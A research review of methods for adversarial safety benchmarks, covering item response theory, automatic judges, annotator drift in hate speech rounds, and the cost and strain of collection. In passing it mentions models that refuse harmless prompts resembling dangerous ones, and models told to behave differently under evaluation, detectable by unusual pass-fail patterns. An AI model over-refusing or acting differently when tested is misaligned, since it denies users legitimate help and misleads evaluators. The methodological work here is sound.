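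Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the method to six safety tests. One contained 1,000 of the human-written attacks that Anthropic collected in 2022. Of the 77 models tested, 67 handled more than 95% of these attacks safely, so raw scores barely separate them. Their estimated abilities still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, which makes the safest models easier to rank, but the size of the gaps between them is less certain. A score of 95.7% on 1,000 items means 43 failures and a score of 99.9% means one, so nearly five units of ability depend on about 42 items.

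Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran up to 192 models on eight safety tests and found that no single ability explained the results well. One factor accounted for 47% of the variation between models, while three factors (strictness in refusing, truthfulness and handling of harm that depends on context) accounted for 77%. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones that look dangerous.

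This matters for adversarial rounds because the mix of hateful and harmless messages can change between them. If most items in one round are hateful and most in the next are harmless but look hateful, a classifier that simply flags more messages will do better on the first round and worse on the second. With a single ability score, this would look like a change in safety. Organisers should therefore link the error rates for hateful and harmless messages separately.

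The small number of models is another obstacle. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two groups and picked the 25 items that best separated the models in one group. On a test called AdvBench, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other group. Statistical constraints that discourage extreme estimates raised this to 68%. *RIDE* (2025) gives a more reassuring result for 2,000 maths problems, whose estimated difficulties barely changed when the researchers added five models to the original 35. But adding five models to 35 can't change the estimates much, so the random split is the tougher check. With only the four classifiers from the hate speech rounds, the estimates would be close to useless. Organisers would have to run dozens of other models on every round's items, which takes fairly little effort for classifiers but much more for chatbots,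 whose replies need judging.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes recent versions of the method that use success rates from repeated runs, which suit generative models better than a single pass-or-fail result.

None of this automatically corrects target-model bias. The formula gives each item one difficulty for all models, but an item written against B is harder for B than for another model of the same ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that a statistic that flags improbable patterns of passes and failures can detect models told to behave differently under evaluation. It might also reveal which models a round is unfair to, but they did not test this. No published study appears to have used item response theory to link rounds of human adversarial writing on a safety test.

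### When the judge changes too

In rounds against chatbots and agents, the judge's mistakes can also distort comparisons. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, so successes per attempt in one round cannot be compared with successes per attacker in another. The rates must also validly measure those quantities, and they may fail to do so even when the judge is equally accurate for both models.

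The reported success rate has two parts:

reported rate = (true rate × share of successes that the judge recognises) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures that the judge counts as successes)

Suppose half of the attacks on each of two models really succeed. For the first model, the judge correctly labels 90% of the successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the reported rate is 60%. For the second, it correctly labels 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time about both models, yet the first looks much less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two automatic judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. They recommend checking the judge's errors separately for each model.

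The judge can also change between rounds. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that upgrading an AI essay grader to a newer version in the same family could shift scores by up to 13% of the scale. Essay grading differs from safety judging, but a shift of that size would exceed most of the differences between rounds. Rerunning the old judge may also be impossible, as one grader became unavailable during the study. The researchers recommend regularly rescoring a fixed set of essays, and in their test, rescoring just 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. Organisers of adversarial rounds could rescore saved replies from earlier rounds in the same way, without any new attacks.

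## How do annotators and their labels change from round to round?

As the model changes from round to round, annotators learn what fools it, some leave and others join, and the meaning of the label can shift as organisers revise the guidelines and the messages become harder to judge. These changes are called annotator drift, and they are one reason error rates from different rounds are hard to compare. The causes of drift are easy to confuse. If annotators start to agree less, for example, the newcomers may be careless, the guidelines may be vague, or the writers may have become better at finding borderline cases.

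### What annotators learned

During round 2 of the Dynabench hate speech project, several annotators found sentences that fooled the model and reused them, changing only the group mentioned. Vidgen and colleagues learned from discussions with these annotators that they did this both to cover many groups and to raise their own success rate by exploiting each weakness as fully as possible.

An annotator who reuses one sentence for 20 groups can produce 20 model errors that expose only one weakness. After retraining, the model can get all 20 right by learning a single pattern. Vidgen and colleagues therefore banned these templates. The ban removed an easy way to fool the model, which may explain some of the fall in the model's error rate between rounds 2 and 3.

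The attack types assigned in round 2 also led some annotators to write unrealistic messages. One type, for example, called for hate in rarely used words, and the guidance suggested replacing "scum" with "sour misanthropes". Vidgen and colleagues responded by stressing realism in the guidelines, which they updated after every round.

Annotators also learn the guidelines, which can make labels more consistent. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) describes four rounds of German hate speech collection. Agreement on newly written examples, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.83 in round 1, 0.99 in round 2 (on only 138 examples) and 0.89 in round 4. Goldzycher and colleagues believe that writers produced clearer cases in the later rounds. They had told the writers from the start to avoid the grey area of the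 definition. Clearer cases make the labels more reliable, but a test built from them is a poor measure of how models handle borderline messages.

### Why agreement fell in the English rounds

In the English rounds, agreement fell sharply. Vidgen and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, as with kappa. If hateful and harmless labels are equally common, two random labels differ half the time. An alpha of 0.815 then means that about 9% of pairs of labels on the same text differ, and an alpha of 0.52 means that 24% do.

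The table shows alpha alongside the share of animosity, meaning subtle or mocking hate. The fourth column is estimated from the published error rates.

| Round | Alpha | Animosity, share of hateful entries | Animosity, share of entries that fooled the model | Entries sent to an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.815 | 15% | 9% | 760 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 24% | 23% | 981 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 29% | 23% | 967 |

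The growth of animosity explains at most about half of the drop in alpha in round 3. Vidgen and colleagues point out that people tend to disagree more about animosity, and its share (fourth column) jumps in the same round. But even if validators had labelled every animosity entry by tossing a coin, and had agreed about everything else as often as they did in round 2, alpha would have fallen only to about 0.69.

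The switch in round 3 to messages based on real posts may explain more of the drop, since such messages can be hard to judge even when they are not animosity.

The way validators checked entries probably also affected how much they agreed. Only original entries that had fooled the model went to three to five validators. Noise makes up more of a better model's apparent errors, so agreement on those errors can fall even if annotators keep writing the same kinds of message. Validators could also flag an entry because it seemed unrealistic or they disagreed about the type of hate. The alpha calculation treats every flag as a vote that the entry was wrong, so some of the recorded disagreement may have had nothing to do with whether a message was hateful. The number of entries that went to an expert rose by less than a third.

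The emoji rounds show that subtler hate doesn't have to lower agreement. Animosity rose from 7% to 28% of the hateful entries over those three rounds, but Kirk and colleagues report agreement of 0.90 to 0.91 on original entries in every round. They used a different statistic, Randolph's kappa, but the two are similar when the labels are balanced. More importantly, their validators checked every entry, including the easy ones that had not fooled the model. Kirk and colleagues had also told annotators to write messages that were clearly hateful or clearly harmless.

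New annotators probably did not cause most of the drop. Ten annotators worked on the English text rounds for 12 weeks, and another ten worked only in the final four weeks. If the four rounds were about equally long, the second group started around round 4, after most of the drop.

An alpha of 0.52 is also not unusual for hate speech. *Learning from the Worst* compares its later figures with 0.45 for an earlier dataset. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), annotators who relabelled existing datasets reached 0.52 on hate speech, compared with 0.68 and 0.71 on two other tasks. The 0.815 from round 2 may need the most explanation.

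Alpha can stay almost the same even when people's labels change a lot. *WarBias* (2026), a test for stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, had two rounds of validation. In the first, 16 reviewers accepted 90.5% of the items and agreed with each other 83.4% of the time, but alpha was only 0.03, because two people who each accepted 90.5% of items at random would agree about 83% of the time. In the second, 34 reviewers accepted 47.8% of the items and agreed 49.7% of the time, and alpha was −0.01. Organisers should therefore publish the raw agreement and the share of each label alongside alpha.

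### Models that learn the writers

A model can easily learn the individual habits of a small group of writers, as models did to some extent with *Adversarial NLI*. Vidgen and colleagues noticed this in round 2. Their model scored well when the same annotators had written both the training and test data, but its scores dropped substantially when the test messages came from annotators held out of training. For this reason, annotators who had written none of the training data supplied about half of each test set.

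Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, had already studied this effect in three datasets written by crowd workers. Two contained multiple-choice questions and one contained inference items. They tested BERT in four ways:

- They added the writer's identifier to each item, which raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points, although the gain on one dataset could be chance. An identifier can help only if writers have habits that are related to the answers.
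- They trained the model to name the writer. On one of the question sets it recognised the five most productive writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91.
- They tested the model on writers it had never seen. On the other question set, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for five different groups of writers, compared with random test sets of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, and some new writers were easier than average.
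- They moved between 10% and 30% of a test writer's items into the training data, keeping its total size the same. Accuracy on both question sets rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points.

The last experiment is the most convincing, because seeing a few of the new writers' items in training should have made little difference if those items had just been harder. Seeing them did make little difference on the inference dataset, which had about 400,000 items by 380 writers. Geva and colleagues recommend that organisers use different people for training and test data, and that they test the model on new writers' items during collection.

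Vidgen and colleagues don't say how much the held-back writers lowered the hate speech model's score, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Their development set, which they used for tuning, contained only writers who were also in the training data. The table compares macro F1 on that set and on the test set for round 2.

| Model | Trained on round 2? | Development set | Test set | Difference |
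|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | No | 61.1 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| M2 | No | 68.9 | 66.1 | 2.8 |
| M3 | Yes | 85.0 | 77.1 | 7.9 |
| M4 | Yes | 85.3 | 78.0 | 7.3 |

M3 and M4 do seven or eight points worse on the test set, which looks like the effect that Geva and colleagues describe. But M1 also loses nearly seven points, although it trained on no Dynabench messages and so could not have learned these writers' habits. The held-back writers may have written harder messages. M2's smaller loss is evidence against that explanation, so familiarity with the writers could account for anything from about one point to five. Each round held back between one and four people, so one unusually skilled writer could change the result. Geva and colleagues avoided relying on a single split by holding back several groups in turn.

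Repeated rounds make this safeguard harder to maintain. An annotator whose writing is held back for testing in one round has to stay out of the training data in all the others, or the model will learn that person's style. A project with 20 annotators will soon run short of people.

### Who judges

Results also depend on who judges the items, even when the instructions are the same. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had a group of Americans rate 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each rater answered 16 questions about every conversation, and a single "yes" counted as a judgement that the conversation was unsafe. They removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104.

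Trust and safety experts at the company also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of the ordinary raters on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, only the experts saw a problem, and in 4% only the majority did. Switching from ordinary raters to experts between rounds would therefore raise the share of conversations labelled unsafe by 26 percentage points, even if the chatbot stayed the same. The exact figure applies only to this sample, which the researchers selected partly by its safety labels.

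Racial and ethnic background also mattered, though less clearly. On one measure, Latino raters agreed with each other most. On two others, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. These results concern agreement within a group, not how strict the group is, and they come from small groups of 13 to 25 people. They still show that a panel's composition can affect how much its members disagree, and Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some characteristics influence safety judgements more than others.

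Most projects use far fewer raters, so a label can also easily flip between rounds by chance, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Suppose that 40% of people would call a certain reply unsafe. A panel of three picked at random will call it unsafe by majority vote 35% of the time, so two such panels will disagree about 46% of the time.

One annotator can also distort a round's labels. In the third German round, annotators checked newspaper sentences that the model had classified as hate speech and agreed with the model on 87 of them. An expert overruled 40 of these judgements, all from the same annotator, who had counted attacks on unprotected groups and quotations of other people's hate. The annotator did this even though Goldzycher and colleagues had clarified the guidelines on both points after round 1.

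### How organisers can detect drift

Vidgen and colleagues published an identifier for the annotator with every entry, which is the simplest safeguard. Without identifiers, nobody could have traced the 40 mistakes to one person or kept some writers out of the training data. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) provides a field for annotators' demographics, so that later users can see whose judgement the labels reflect.

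When some annotators stay from one round to the next, researchers can better explain a change in agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three-way agreement fell from 62% to 39% when a new annotator joined two experienced ones. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. If all three had been new, the researchers could not have told whether the items had become harder. In *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of how models detect mental health crises, the same two experts labelled three rounds of 60 items together and revised the categories. The project then added more annotators and trained them on the earlier disagreements.

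When guidelines change, earlier labels need to be checked against the new rules. Goldzycher and colleagues had an expert review every round 1 item and adjust its label to the new rules. The annotators for *ALTO* (2026), a dataset on online abuse in Arabic, French and Swahili, also relabelled earlier items after a rule change. Vidgen and colleagues do not report relabelling, so "hateful" may mean something slightly different in round 1 than in round 4.

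Organisers can also have annotators relabel a fixed sample of old items in every round, even if the rules stay the same. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If 30 of 200 labels change, 15 in each direction, the annotators are probably inconsistent. If 27 of the 30 change from harmless to hateful, the annotators have become stricter. No published hate speech round appears to include such a sample, but the German project did something similar. In round 4, its nine annotators each received about 300 difficult items from earlier rounds to edit, and they disputed the existing labels of 132, or roughly 5%.

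*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, gives an idea of how much inconsistency to expect. Two annotators labelled their reactions to a common turn of phrase, and they were not told that 80 items appeared twice. One annotator repeated the earlier label on 61 of these items and the other on 67. One also called the phrase annoying more often in the second batch, done on a different day, although the rate was steady within each batch. This rise would have been easy to mistake for a change in the texts.

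Items with a known answer can reveal carelessness. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) describes a project that mixed in such items at a rate of 2%. The organisers paused and retrained annotators who fell below the required standard and reviewed the affected batches. In the *WarBias* round where reviewers agreed with each other only half the time, they still caught 79.8% of the planted errors, so they can't all have been clicking at random. Long runs of identical labels are another warning sign. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that agreement fell most steeply in the batches where two annotators produced more of these runs.

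Such checks work badly when the "known" answer is a matter of opinion. Professional raters for *Adversarial Nibbler* were right on 92% of the test images but only 82% of the test prompts. The organisers kept one rater who did poorly on the prompts, because that person seemed careful and was often just unsure. Talking to annotators can help. Kirk and colleagues interviewed each annotator while reviewing 289 HatemojiCheck items that annotators had disputed or called unrealistic, and concluded that 119 of the items were themselves ambiguous or unrealistic.

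Organisers should also keep the individual votes, because a majority label discards information that later users may need. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, at least one of the five raters saw stereotypes or bias in 150 submissions, at least two did in 22, and a majority did in only three. Someone who has all the votes can apply the same threshold to every round, or check whether a model's apparent improvement depends on the threshold.

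## What does a round cost, in money and in strain on annotators?

Adversarial rounds cost more than ordinary data collection, mainly because organisers pay for many failed attempts and then pay other people to check the successful ones. Holding writers back, relabelling old items and collecting several votes on each message all add to the cost.

### Recorded prices

Kiela and colleagues got prices for three inference datasets from the people who made them. A validated example cost about $1.00 for *Adversarial NLI*, whose writers tried to fool a model, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, whose writers did not. These crowdsourcing prices are from before 2021, so they are better for comparing methods than for planning a budget today.

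The $1.00 may also understate the price of a test item. Kiela and colleagues do not say whether it is an average over all submissions. If it is, each confirmed model error cost about $10.50, because only 9.52% of submissions were confirmed errors.

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) report spending about $27,000 on 36,000 reading questions that had fooled a model, or 75 cents each. The total included training and screening the workers. Of the 1,386 people who completed the training task, 752 qualified, and the researchers later threw out all the work of 99 people. The price was low partly because other workers checked only the 6,000 questions set aside for tuning and testing.

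For the hate speech rounds on Dynabench, Vidgen and colleagues paid their 20 trained annotators £16 an hour, including for training and meetings, over about four months. They do not report the total hours. If everyone had worked 35 hours a week, wages would have come to about £90,000, or £2.17 per message and £6 per message that fooled a model. The hours were flexible, so the true figures are probably lower.

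Besides wages, the project needed two experts in online hate to oversee the work and expert annotators to review about 3,700 disputed entries. Training each model took up to about a day on eight graphics processors, and the models then had to run on a server fast enough to respond to people as they wrote.

Comparable prices from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. The 2025 challenge against AI agents offered $171,800 in prizes and drew about 1.8 million attempts, or 10 cents per attempt and $2.77 per success. These figures exclude the cost of running 22 models and judging the results. Prizes also shift much of the cost to the participants, since the fund averaged only about $86 per person for a month-long contest.

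### Why the price rises as models improve

Four numbers determine the price of a confirmed model error:

- a = the cost of one attempt
- s = the share of attempts that fool the model, by the writer's own label
- v = the cost of checking one of those items
- q = the share of checked items that other people confirm

Every attempt costs a, and the share s of attempts also needs checking, so the average cost per attempt is a + s·v. Only the share s·q ends up in the test. Dividing the first by the second gives

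cost per kept item = (a + s·v) ÷ (s·q)

Suppose an attempt costs $0.40, checking an attempt that fools the model costs $0.60, and validators confirm 80% of the items they check. If half of all attempts fool the model, each kept item costs $1.75. If a better model is fooled by only one attempt in ten, each kept item costs $5.75, and at one in a hundred it costs about $51. A test of 1,000 items would then cost roughly $51,000, with no change in wages or checking fees.

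Checking adds the same 75 cents to each of these prices (v ÷ q). All of the increase comes from failed attempts, so cheaper checking would save little once a model is hard to fool.

The table applies the same assumed prices to the rates from two real projects, so the differences in the last column come only from s and q. The column does not show what the organisers paid.

| Project and target model | Attempts that fooled the model (s) | Share confirmed (q) | Cost per kept item at the assumed prices |
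|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI*, BiDAF | 59.4% | 88% | $1.45 |
| *Beat the AI*, BERT | 47.1% | 85% | $1.70 |
| *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa | 44.0% | 83% | $1.83 |
| *Adversarial NLI*, round 1, BERT | 29.7% | 62% | $3.15 |
| *Adversarial NLI*, round 2, RoBERTa | 16.6% | 49% | $6.19 |
| *Adversarial NLI*, round 3, RoBERTa | 17.5% | 49% | $5.87 |

The two projects are not comparable, because *Beat the AI* kept a question if just one of three validators gave a matching answer. Within each project, both the success rate and the share confirmed fell when a stronger model became the target, and both drops raise the price of a kept item. If validators in round 2 of *Adversarial NLI* had still confirmed 62% of the items, a kept item would have cost $4.88 instead of $6.19.

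Kiela and colleagues cite *Beat the AI* as evidence that the time needed per valid example also rose with stronger models. The published times support this only in part. Workers wrote up to five questions per task, and the average task took 552 seconds against BiDAF (an older and weaker model), 722 against BERT and 686 against RoBERTa. The time fell slightly from BERT to RoBERTa, although RoBERTa was the hardest to fool. Workers may have become quicker with practice, or they may have written fewer questions per task.

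Every task paid $2.00, whichever model the annotator was trying to fool. At the average completion times, that is about $13 an hour against BiDAF and $10 to $10.50 against the two stronger models, so workers bore some of the extra cost of the stronger models through lower hourly pay.

*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) reports a smaller experiment in which people working alone needed almost 26 minutes for each successful attack. Pairs needed 46 minutes of combined working time, and groups of three needed 74. These results give no sign that teamwork reduces the total working time per success, but they are based on only 45 successes, five of them from the groups of three.

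### Helping annotators find more errors

Organisers can lower the price by making attempts faster or more likely to succeed. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tested a writing assistant that does both. Workers again wrote questions about a short passage, trying to fool an ELECTRA model that had already trained on adversarial questions. A second model suggested questions, which workers could accept, edit or ignore. In some versions, a tool also suggested answers.

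The researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to 20 versions of the task and collected 2,000 validated questions for each. The table shows four of these versions. Both assistants in the table had been trained on earlier adversarial questions.

| Version | Median time per question | Validated model error rate | Time per confirmed model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model to fool, no assistant | 57 s | 0.63% | 192 min |
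| Model to fool, no assistant | 62 s | 1.86% | 81 min |
| Model to fool, assistant offers its most probable questions | 39 s | 5.63% | 16 min |
| Model to fool, assistant offers questions the target answers badly | 44 s | 9.46% | 11 min |

The best assistant cut the working time per confirmed error from 81 minutes to 11. At the £16 an hour of the hate speech rounds, that would reduce the writer's wages per error from about £21.60 to £3. The paper's two headline gains, a 37% reduction in time per question and a more than fivefold rise in the error rate, come from different versions of the assistant, but the version in the last row came close to achieving both.

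The faster method produced better training data by one measure and worse by another. A model trained on the questions from the last row scored 30.3 on the hardest adversarial test, while a model trained on unassisted adversarial questions scored 26.9. On a collection of tests from other sources, the first model scored 55.2 and the second scored 58.8.

In a safety test, an assistant trained on old attacks will tend to suggest similar ones. If the organisers select suggestions that the target model gets wrong, the test will be tied even more closely to that model. Nobody has shown that the time savings carry over to hate speech or jailbreaks, and a company may be reluctant to build an assistant that suggests abuse.

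Goldzycher and colleagues tried other kinds of help when they built GAHD, a German hate speech dataset of 10,996 examples, using a different method in each of four rounds. They hired seven annotators for 30 hours each and later added two more with leftover money. To compare the rounds, they trained a classifier on ordinary German datasets plus 800 examples from one round, then measured how its accuracy changed on the German version of HateCheck.

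| Round | What annotators did | Share of examples that fooled the model | Change in HateCheck accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote freely | 41.3% | +2.8 |
| 2 | Checked translated messages from the English rounds | Nearly 100% | +1.2 |
| 3 | Checked newspaper sentences that the model had flagged as hate | Nearly 100% | −2.1 |
| 4 | Edited difficult earlier examples to flip their label | 37.8% | +1.3 |
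| All four | 800 examples drawn from the whole dataset | | +9.8 |

(Annotators also wrote a few new messages in rounds 2 and 4, which are not counted in the third column.)

The near-perfect rates in rounds 2 and 3 are by design, since annotators saw only items on which the model appeared to be wrong. A program searched for these items, so each attempt cost almost nothing and nearly all the money went to checking them. For round 3, the researchers ran the model on a million newspaper sentences, and it flagged 8,056 as hate speech. Newspapers rarely publish hate speech, so almost every flag was a false alarm.

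These cheap examples helped little on their own, probably in part because their labels were unbalanced. About 74% of the round 2 examples were hateful, compared with 1.5% in round 3. The mixture did far better than any single round. Round 1 was also fairly balanced, so balance alone cannot explain this, and the variety of methods probably helped too.

Goldzycher and colleagues describe their methods as more efficient, but their main results do not compare the time per example between rounds. The methods also have drawbacks for testing. The English originals of the round 2 messages are public, so a model's training data may include them. And a classifier that never flags anything would score well on a test made only of newspaper sentences.

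Organisers who mainly want training data can save money more simply by having people attack a weaker model. *Beat the AI* measured how well RoBERTa answered questions that people had written to fool it. After training on 10,000 ordinary questions, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 22.1. Training on questions written against BiDAF, a weaker model, raised this to 39.9, and training on questions written against RoBERTa itself raised it only to 41.0. The BiDAF questions were almost as useful, and they were cheaper because people fooled BiDAF much more easily.

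### The strain of writing and reading abuse

The hate speech rounds produced 22,262 hateful messages, more than 1,100 per annotator on average. Annotators also read each other's work, and collecting more votes on each label makes it more reliable but exposes more people to the abuse. In the last two rounds, annotators also had to look for real hate online.

All 20 annotators had seen other people targeted by online abuse, and 11 had been targets themselves. That experience may help them recognise subtle hate, but it could also make the work more distressing.

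Vidgen and colleagues followed published guidance on protecting annotators and monitoring their well-being, and supervised their visits to hateful sites. Annotators worked flexible hours, attended a daily meeting and could message the experts at any time. Much of this contact was for training and feedback, but it also gave supervisors a chance to notice if someone was struggling. They kept the team small partly so that they could look after people properly, although each person in a small team has to write more.

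This literature has little evidence on how such work affects people. Vidgen and colleagues do not report what their monitoring found. *Building a Benchmark Dataset for Robust German Hate Speech Detection* (Schneider and Goldzycher, 2024), the final report on the German project, lists psychological harm from constant exposure as one reason platforms cannot filter hate by hand. It cites a 2023 study by Pluta and colleagues, which found that exposure to hate speech impaired the brain mechanisms people use to understand others' pain. That study was not about annotators, so it cannot show how months of this paid work affect people, or whether writing abuse is worse than reading it.

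Methods that save money can increase the strain on annotators. In the second German round, annotators checked 3,996 translated messages, about three-quarters of them hateful. Someone who checks ready-made abuse reads far more of it in an hour than someone who has to invent it. The newspaper round was probably much easier to bear, because almost everything in it was harmless. Hiring professional raters, as Adversarial Nibbler did for disturbing images, shifts the exposure from the participants to the raters.

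Organisers could learn more about the strain on annotators by giving them the same short well-being questionnaire before, during and after a project, and by recording how much abuse each person wrote and read. They would also need to follow up with people who quit early, because those who suffered most may quit first.

### Whether a longer life repays the price

Kiela and colleagues suggest that each example collected this way is worth more to researchers and that the datasets may stay useful for longer, in which case the higher price "could turn out to be a bargain." They also hope enthusiasts will attack models for fun and for a place on a leaderboard, which would reduce spending on wages.

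At the reported prices, the extra cost of adversarial writing does not look hard to justify. *Adversarial NLI* cost 56% more per example than MultiNLI, so if the two sets were equally large and informative, it would need to stay useful 56% longer to be equally good value. If a confirmed model error really cost $10.50, the set would need to last about 16 times as long. But a hard test can tell good models apart with fewer items, which would lower that figure.

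The evidence on how long such sets last is mixed. *Adversarial NLI* was still difficult for large models in 2024, though developers had paid it little attention. *Beat the AI* found that a set's difficulty for later models depends heavily on the strength of the model it was written against. The questions written against BiDAF were the easiest to collect, but they left little room for improvement by the time they were published. After training on ordinary questions and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 74.1 on them, close to the 78.5 that people scored. On the questions written against RoBERTa, it reached 52.7, compared with 73.7 for people.

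To test the bet properly, organisers would give two teams equal budgets to build test sets for the same safety task at the same time. One team would write against a strong model and the other would write without one. The organisers would keep both sets private and run the leading new models on them each year, leaving out close relatives of the model the first team wrote against. They would record when each set stopped separating the new models, and check whether the remaining errors were real or came from bad labels. They would need to repeat the comparison on several tasks, because a single pair of sets could differ by chance.

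A third team should have the same total budget but spend it on a small, ordinary test set every year. If an adversarial item costs $5.75 and an ordinary one costs $0.50, the organisers could replace an ordinary set of the same size 11 times for the price of one adversarial set. The adversarial set is worth its price only if it is more useful than that whole series.
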